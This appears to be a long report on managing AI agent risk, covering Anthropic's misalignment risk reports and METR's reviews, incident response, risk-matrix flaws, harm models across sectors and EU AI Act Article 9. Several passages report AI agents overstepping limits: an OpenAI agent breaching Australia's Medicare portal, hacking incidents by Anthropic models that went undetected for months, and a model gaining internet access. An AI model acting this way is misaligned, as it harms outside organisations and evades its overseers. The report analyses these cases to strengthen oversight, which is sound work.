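Anthropic has published something close to a safety case since October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), released that month, found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

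Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about misalignment in eight main claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely, and that the company has considered enough ways things could go wrong. That last claim is the argument for completeness that Barrett and colleagues found missing from DeepMind's safety case. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors but can hardly count as independent because Claude is the family of models being assessed.

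In February, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the August edition raised it to "low" because of the hacking incidents. The August edition also disclosed that Anthropic's staff were already heavily using an unreleased model more capable than any the company sold at the time.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher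 risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

How long a low risk rating lasts depends on the reason for it. Suppose two agents at the opticians have the same residual rating for wrong cancellations. The diary software blocks the first from making them, while the second hasn't yet learned to use the cancellation screen. If a better model is installed in both, the first agent's rating will still roughly hold, but the second's will no longer be valid. According to METR, Anthropic's position is closer to the second agent's, and Anthropic releases a better model every few months. Anyone who accepts a risk because the model lacks a capability should record what that capability is, and treat the acceptance as expired when a new model has it.

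METR had earlier reached a similar verdict on the part of the February report about AI automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. A reviewer who checked only the conclusion would have passed the report, and Anthropic would have had no reason to improve a method that might give the wrong answer next time.

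In its August report, Anthropic judged that it had not reached its warning threshold, but with less confidence than before. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI began to speed it up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but concluded that the company's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July. Anthropic had also updated this threshold since its previous report. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold, but readers need to see whether the models would have crossed the old one, for the same reason that the Ministry of Defence discourages teams from changing their criteria when a system fails them.

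The developer's terms limit what reviewers can do. For the October review, METR worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw much more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that such access still depends on company policy and falls far short of the independence expected of bank examiners. METR could still tell readers that something was missing and whether it affected the conclusions, which the Nimrod's independent adviser never did.

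### When an incident reopens an accepted risk

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Both can be right, because a failure that does little damage on one occasion could do more on another.

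A hazard log rates severity and likelihood separately. For example, a developer might have an entry for "an agent gains access to an outside organisation's system", with the exposure of many people's medical records as the worst realistic harm. If an agent gets into a portal and does little there, the severity rating should stay the same, but the likelihood rating has to change, often by more than people expect.

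Suppose that in January the developer was 90 per cent confident that its controls would allow such a breach about once in ten years, and thought there was a 10 per cent chance that they would allow two a year. By the end of June there has been at least one breach. The chance of that within six months is about 5 per cent at the lower rate and 63 per cent at the higher rate.

0.10 × 0.63 ÷ (0.10 × 0.63 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.58

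The developer should now think it more likely than not that its controls are bad, and the expected number of breaches rises from about 0.3 a year to 1.2. These figures are invented, but a single event will have a similar effect on any estimate that treated such an event as very unlikely. The person who accepted the risk in January accepted a lower one, so the acceptance should lapse until someone with at least the same authority has reviewed the new figures.

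If the acceptance lapses, the developer can withdraw only the permission involved, such as internet access, and let the agent continue with work that doesn't need it. OpenAI did something similar after a later incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days from 20 September, and it now runs frontier training without a live internet connection. It can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which limits the damage once somebody has noticed a problem but doesn't help them notice it sooner.

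Developers also have to search for other cases, because the incident they know about may not be the first. Anthropic's experience shows that what they find depends heavily on where they look. It found its first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, and the set came to light in August only because staff were assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. When it rated the risk "very low" in February, it did not know that one of its models had already broken into somebody's system.

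A failed control should reopen the hazard log even if nobody was harmed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. Every sign-off during those months had relied on a control that was partly absent. The company therefore has to review those decisions as well as repair the filter, because a model released on the basis of them may still be in use.

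The person who accepted the risk shouldn't be the only one to decide what the incident means, because both that person and the team that built the control have a reason to call it a one-off. Under the EU code's division of work, the staff who monitor risks could reopen the entry on their own authority, the owner of the risk would propose a response, and the board's committee would see the reopened entry and the proposal before anyone restored the permission.

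Developers can't wait for any of this before telling the people affected. The EU code gives them two to fifteen days to make an initial report of a serious incident to the authorities, depending on its type, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. This period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The rules may not apply to a portal in Australia, but they are a reasonable standard for what the Australian government might have expected. The government took no part in the decision to accept the risk, and until September it had no reason to check which records the agent had reached or to close the security hole the agent had used.

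## Which parts of a harm model carry over between sectors

A harm model defines what counts as harm, who can suffer it, how to rank its severity and how to estimate its likelihood. An organisation has to settle these points before it rates any hazard. The NHS built its harm model around patients, so an airline or insurer that copies the NHS method needs to know which parts still apply when the harm is a lost refund or a cancelled policy.

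The table compares the cases so far. The airline, care-home company, benefits department and insurer are the invented ones from earlier sections.

| Case | What counts as harm | Who suffers it | Who benefits | Who signs | Evidence required | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS hospital | Death, injury, psychological trauma, damage to a patient's well-being | Patients | Patients; the hospital | Top management, after the clinical safety officer approves the record | Hazard log and safety case report | A change to the system or its use; a clinical incident |
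| Airline | Lost money, disclosed data, damage to health | Customers and others named on bookings | The airline; customers who get quick answers | Operations director or chief executive, depending on severity | Tests and samples of real answers, compared with fixed limits | An error rate above the limit; a new model |
| Care-home purchasing | Lost money, unfair choice of supplier, missed deliveries | The company, suppliers, residents | The company | Purchasing manager, finance director or managing director, depending on the risk | Attempted frauds, repeated bids, records of checks | Unusual orders; wider permissions |
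| Government benefits | Nine categories, from cost to safeguarding | Carers and their relatives | Carers; the department | Senior responsible owner | Evidence pack and four numerical thresholds | A missed threshold; a pause event; a new model |
| Home insurer | Foreseeable harm to customers | Policyholders | The insurer; policyholders | Senior manager | No set form, but enough to show reasonable steps | No set list; the firm has to choose its own |
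| AI developer | Mass casualties or enormous economic damage | Potentially anyone | The developer and its users | Varies; at OpenAI, the chief executive | Capability tests, with a safety case or risk report | A more capable model; a serious incident |

Patients stand to gain the most from the hospital's agent and also to suffer the most from it. At the insurer, the firm gets most of the gain and policyholders suffer most of the harm.

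### The steps of the process

The process carries over best, because any organisation can define what an agent is for, list the hazards, add and test controls, and review the result after a change. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) tests how well one such process handles wider harms. It adapts STPA, the method that traces hazards through controllers, actions and feedback, into PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). It then applies PHASE to a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, software that learns how much insulin a patient needs, and image generators that artists use for storyboards.

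The search for unsafe control actions needed little change, but the first step, listing the losses to prevent, needed much more because most STPA guidance concentrates on death, injury, and damage to property or the environment. For the insulin software, the researchers added loss of money, comfort and autonomy. For the sepsis model, they added loss of the patient's privacy and the doctor's reputation. Their list for the image generators includes loss of creativity and diversity but no physical harm.

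Rismani and colleagues also found that a system's role can depend on the instructions given to its users. A doctor may be free to ignore the sepsis warning, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the model in effect controls the doctor, and the doctor's judgment is no longer a safeguard. An agent's hazard log should therefore record whether staff may overrule the agent.

The study is evidence that the steps can be adapted, but not that they reduce harm. The lead author carried out the analyses, none of the three systems was an agent, and nobody measured whether patients or artists were better off. PHASE also doesn't rank the losses. An airline using PHASE would be prompted to consider privacy, but would still have to decide how a leaked passport number compares with a £600 loss.

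Two organisations can follow the same steps and record quite different things if they define "risk" differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. The home insurer could complete every step using the ISO 31000 definition and still leave out harm to the family with the burst pipe.

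Healthcare faced a similar problem when it considered borrowing safety cases from other industries. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases* (Sujan and colleagues) reviewed their use in the car industry, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and the railways. Specialists wrote a rapid review of each industry in early 2011, two other experts checked it, and workshop participants discussed the findings. All six industries had adopted the test of whether risk was reduced as far as reasonably practicable. But companies and regulators often lacked experience with safety cases, and some carmakers' safety cases did little more than meet the letter of the standard.

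The review found no empirical evidence that regulation based on safety cases works better than regulation without them. Aircraft certification does not require a safety case, and aviation has extremely low accident rates. Healthcare also had no agreed level of acceptable risk for a safety case to meet, which is partly why the review recommended that providers begin by describing their risks. A purchasing department is in much the same position. It could start a hazard log soon, but it has no established practice for deciding how many unpaid suppliers are acceptable.

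### Severity: 50,000 small losses or one large one

Severity scales carry over badly because each lists the harms its designers had in mind. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* requires each axis of a matrix to cover every outcome considered possible for the system. The NHS scale meets this requirement only for clinical harm.

Adding a column for money doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a bank's agent has two faults. One charges 50,000 customers a £30 fee they don't owe. The other sends the £1.5 million from one customer's house sale to the wrong account, and the bank can't recover it.

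50,000 × £30 = £1,500,000

1 × £1,500,000 = £1,500,000

The totals are equal, but the ratings depend on the scale.

| Way of rating the loss | 50,000 people lose £30 | One person loses £1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | £1.5 million | £1.5 million |
| Airline's scale, per person | Minor | Major |
| UK government toolkit, per person | 1 (negligible) | 5 (catastrophic) |
| UK government toolkit, total | 5 (catastrophic) | 5 (catastrophic) |

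Whether the loss should be rated per person depends on how rich the house seller and the people charged the £30 fee are. The reason to rate it that way is that the seller may be ruined, while most people can absorb the fee. Economists often assume that losing a given share of one's wealth does the same harm at any level of wealth. On that assumption, the harm from losing an amount L out of wealth w is ln(w ÷ (w − L)).

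Suppose the house seller had £1.6 million. The harm from losing £1.5 million of it is ln 16, or about 2.8. If the other 50,000 customers also have £1.6 million each, the harm from their fees adds up to about 0.9. If they have £20,000 each, it adds up to 75, which is 27 times the harm to the house seller. The fees do more harm in total unless those customers have more than about £540,000 each. The formula is crude, but it doesn't support a scale that always ranks the single large loss first.

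A £30 loss can also be serious. If the fee leaves one customer in 200 unable to pay for food or rent, 250 people suffer a loss that the airline's scale would rate as "considerable". The bank will probably hear about the fees late, because few people spend an afternoon trying to recover £30, whereas a house seller who has lost £1.5 million will hire a lawyer. The log should therefore record the number of people affected, the worst individual loss and the total as separate figures. The airline's monthly limits on the number of cases also help, because 50,000 minor losses would far exceed its limit of 300.

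The same problem affects physical quantities. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a matrix can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks, rated on a US military matrix. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest rating for frequency. The one-ounce spill is negligible in severity, so it is rated a medium risk. The ten-pound spill is at least marginal, so it is rated high, even though that leak loses less fuel over a week.

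1 oz × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 oz = 52.5 lb a week

The leak with the lower rating loses more than five times as much fuel. The bank could make the same mistake by rating the loss per person. If the wrong fee reached 60,000 customers, it would cost them £1.8 million in total but still be rated far below the house sale.

Better-placed boundaries reduce these errors but cannot remove them. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why. If risk is likelihood multiplied by severity, risks of equal size lie on a curve, but the cells of a matrix have straight edges, so some risks in a higher-rated cell are smaller than some in a lower-rated one.

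Cox found that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when the frequent hazards are mild and the severe ones rare, which is common. In a two-by-two matrix whose scales run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5, a hazard with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.10 is "medium" because one of its ratings is high, although the product of the two numbers is only 0.065. A hazard with likelihood 0.40 and severity 0.35 is "low", although its product is 0.14. If likelihood and severity add up to 0.75 for every hazard in the log, every "medium" hazard has a smaller product than every "low" one.

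Multiplying scores, as the UK government's toolkit and Singapore's ARC framework do, creates another error, because the scores are only ranks. In the UK toolkit, a £2,000 loss scores 2 for impact and a £10 million loss scores 5. If the smaller loss scores 3 for likelihood and the larger scores 1, their products are 6 and 5, so the smaller loss ranks as the greater risk. That ranking would be right only if the larger loss were more than 5,000 times less likely.

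Krisper would replace matrices with estimates in real units, with ranges to show uncertainty. That suits wrong refunds, which the airline can count and price. It doesn't help a team compare a refund with a leaked diagnosis, because the two have no common unit. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) also reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, in which a matrix did not always explain risks better than text.

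Under Cox's rules, a hazard in the lowest likelihood band gets the lowest rating, however severe it is. The NHS matrix breaks one of these rules by rating every catastrophic hazard 3 or above. This can exaggerate some negligible risks, but that seems better than underrating catastrophes, because people have the least evidence about how likely the rare ones are.

### Likelihood when somebody wants the harm to happen

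Likelihood estimates carry over reasonably well when errors are common and accidental. The airline can sample its agent's answers much as the eye clinic can sample cancellations. Fraudsters and stalkers make such estimates less reliable because they look for cases where the agent fails.

Suppose an agent reveals a customer's address in response to one wording in 10,000. If 5,000 callers a year ask about an address in their own words, the agent would make this mistake about once every two years on average, but an attacker with a script can try 10,000 wordings in an evening.

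1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The attacker has a 63 per cent chance of finding a wording that works, and can then use it every time or sell it to others. The test result of one in 10,000 was accurate for ordinary callers but is almost useless for estimating how often the harm will now happen.

Controls can also change what attackers do. If the care-home company stops its agent from editing bank details, a fraudster may start forging delivery notes, so controlling one hazard can make another more likely. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* advises against ranking threats by category, partly because the categories can hide that one threat is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. According to Ziosi and colleagues, methods for anticipating the misuse of frontier AI remain immature, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse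 their systems.

For these hazards, the log should record what an attack would cost, what the attacker would gain, and how much damage they could do before being stopped. If an attack costing £50 could steal £5,000, the team should assume that someone will try it. Dobbe (2022) argues more generally in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* against treating safety as a low probability of failure. Teams should expect the model to fail and examine the measures that take over when it does. The care-home company's block on changes to bank details is such a measure, and repeated attempts do not weaken it.

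### Acceptable risk when the firm gains

Doctors often accept a risk because they judge that the treatment does more good than harm. This reasoning is persuasive when the patient who bears the risk is also the one who may benefit, and can discuss the choice beforehand. It is weaker when a firm gains and its customers bear the risk.

Suppose an insurer's agent saves £400,000 a year in salaries, while its errors cost customers £150,000 that they never recover.

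£400,000 − £150,000 = £250,000

The insurer could report a net benefit of £250,000, but its customers are £150,000 worse off. Economists distinguish between changes whose winners could compensate the losers and changes whose winners actually do. The insurer could repay the whole £150,000 and still be £250,000 ahead, so it should find the customers and pay them rather than use the salary savings to excuse their losses. But money can't undo a death or the disclosure of someone's address to a violent former partner.

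Customers may share the gain through lower premiums or shorter queues, and those benefits should count for the people who get them. But £2 off everyone's premium doesn't make up for one family's £18,000 repair bill. The firm's estimates are also likely to favour the agent, because the firm knows its salary bill to the pound but not its customers' losses. The FCA's test of foreseeable harm is stricter in one respect, because it includes whether customers understood and accepted the risk.

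Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2017), in *How can health care organisations make and justify decisions about risk reduction?*, examined whether healthcare could borrow other industries' rules for acceptable risk. They interviewed 21 people from aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and transport, then held a workshop for people from healthcare and surveyed them. Of those surveyed, 83 per cent wanted healthcare to develop its own idea of acceptable risk instead of adopting ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Respondents split evenly on whether ALARP should be a requirement or only guidance, and none thought the NHS should do without a common standard. The survey was small. The healthcare panel had 20 members, but the published percentages are all consistent with 12 respondents.

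They are cautious partly because ALARP does not depend on whether an organisation can afford a precaution. The NHS has a fixed budget, so money spent on making one ward safer may be taken from another. An airline has less excuse for omitting a precaution, because it can raise fares or stop using the agent.

The interviews also show how much judgement ALARP requires in the industries that use it. Companies commonly started from a figure of around £1 million for preventing one death, then sometimes raised it for ethical reasons or to protect their reputation. One chemical engineer had never seen anyone put numbers on a measure that moved risk from one group of people to another. Companies have no similar figure for a lost right of appeal, so an airline or insurer that uses the ALARP test must decide for itself what value to put on preventing that harm.

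### Harms that a clinical scale leaves out

If a lender's agent unfairly rejects a disabled customer's application, the decision may look reasonable until somebody finds similar customers whom the agent accepted. Because the harm shows up across decisions, the log needs an entry for the difference between groups, with evidence from matched applications. A low average loss doesn't excuse these refusals, because refusing a customer for a bad reason wrongs them even if they get the same loan elsewhere the next day.

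Loss of privacy is difficult to rate because its severity depends on who receives the information. The number of leaked records is a poor measure of severity, since publishing 10,000 shoe sizes may hurt nobody, while giving one address to the wrong person may lead to a murder.

People can lose legal rights without noticing. Suppose a benefits agent wrongly tells 1,000 people that they can't appeal, and they miss the deadline. If 300 of them would have won £2,000 each, the agent has cost them £600,000. The other 700 would have lost their appeals, but they have still missed the chance to have someone independent check the decision. None of the 1,000 has much reason to complain, since they all believe what the agent told them.

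Dobbe describes a much worse case from the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. The Dutch data protection authority found that the government had used a risk classification system in these cases. Many families fell deeply into debt and had to sell their homes or cars, and some of the accused took their own lives. Dobbe argues that a proper analysis would have included the effects of a wrong accusation on a family and led to better ways of contesting one. A clinical hazard log might have recorded the suicides but would have had no entry for the false accusations.

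A careful company may still miss damage to competition. Suppose 100 care-home companies each spend £4 million a year through agents built on the same model, and the model slightly favours national suppliers. If each company moves 10 per cent of its spending, or £400,000 a year, away from local firms, it may still get good supplies, but the local firms lose £40 million a year in total. If enough of them close, every care home may later pay more. No company could detect this from its own hazard log, but a competition regulator could find it by comparing many companies' orders.

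The need for independent expertise carries over from the NHS, but its choice of a clinician doesn't, because clinicians have no special knowledge of these harms. A welfare rights adviser may best understand the harm of a missed appeal, and perhaps someone who has run a small firm would best understand the harm of a biased choice of supplier. Like the airline's head of complaints, these experts should report to someone outside the project.

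### One safety argument for every sector

Habli and colleagues are more optimistic about how much sectors can share. Their BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) is a template for the safety case of any AI system, from a specialised image classifier to a general-purpose model. Their examples include a robot that helps people dress, a drone, and a satellite that detects wildfires.

The template starts with an ethical argument. A system argument supports it and covers the hazards of the whole system in its setting. Arguments about the AI models inside the system come below the system argument. The ethical argument draws on four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. Under justice, the safety case must show that benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. It must also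 show that no group bears risk without any benefit, and that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities.

The template addresses cases where a firm gains while its customers bear the risk. The insurer would have to show what the agent does for policyholders as well as for the insurer's salary costs, and a supplier who loses work because of a biased purchasing agent would count as an affected party. A company that adopted the template would also find it harder to leave privacy or fairness to another department.

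Each sector still has to supply its own performance requirements. In the wildfire example, the system must locate a fire to within 200 metres, detect 95 per cent of fires in the images it takes, and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. These requirements come from firefighting and do not apply to refunds.

Sectors can share an argument's structure, as Habli and colleagues say, but much of the disagreement between sectors is about its content. For example, "fairly distributed" could mean that everyone faces the same risk, that poorer customers face less, or that the firm pays for every loss. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into specific requirements. Their examples illustrate the template but don't test whether people in different industries would use it to reach sound decisions.

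### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

European law already covers several of these harms in one process. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The process must cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and consider whether it could harm children or other vulnerable people. The provider must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

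Fundamental rights include privacy, freedom from discrimination and access to a court, so Article 9 covers most of what a clinical scale leaves out. It fits financial loss and damage to competition less well, unless the loss also affects a protected right. The Act doesn't specify how to compare an injury with a breach of privacy, how much risk is acceptable, or who at the provider must accept it. A company could meet Article 9 using the steps in this section, but it would still need its own severity scale and a named signatory.

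Article 9 also applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. Agents that handle airline refunds or amend home insurance probably fall outside this category. The main duty falls on the provider, although public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain systems.

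Under the original Act, these duties would apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A provider should check the amended Act for the date that applies to its system, and a deployer that launches an agent before then can ask for the same risk analysis in the contract.
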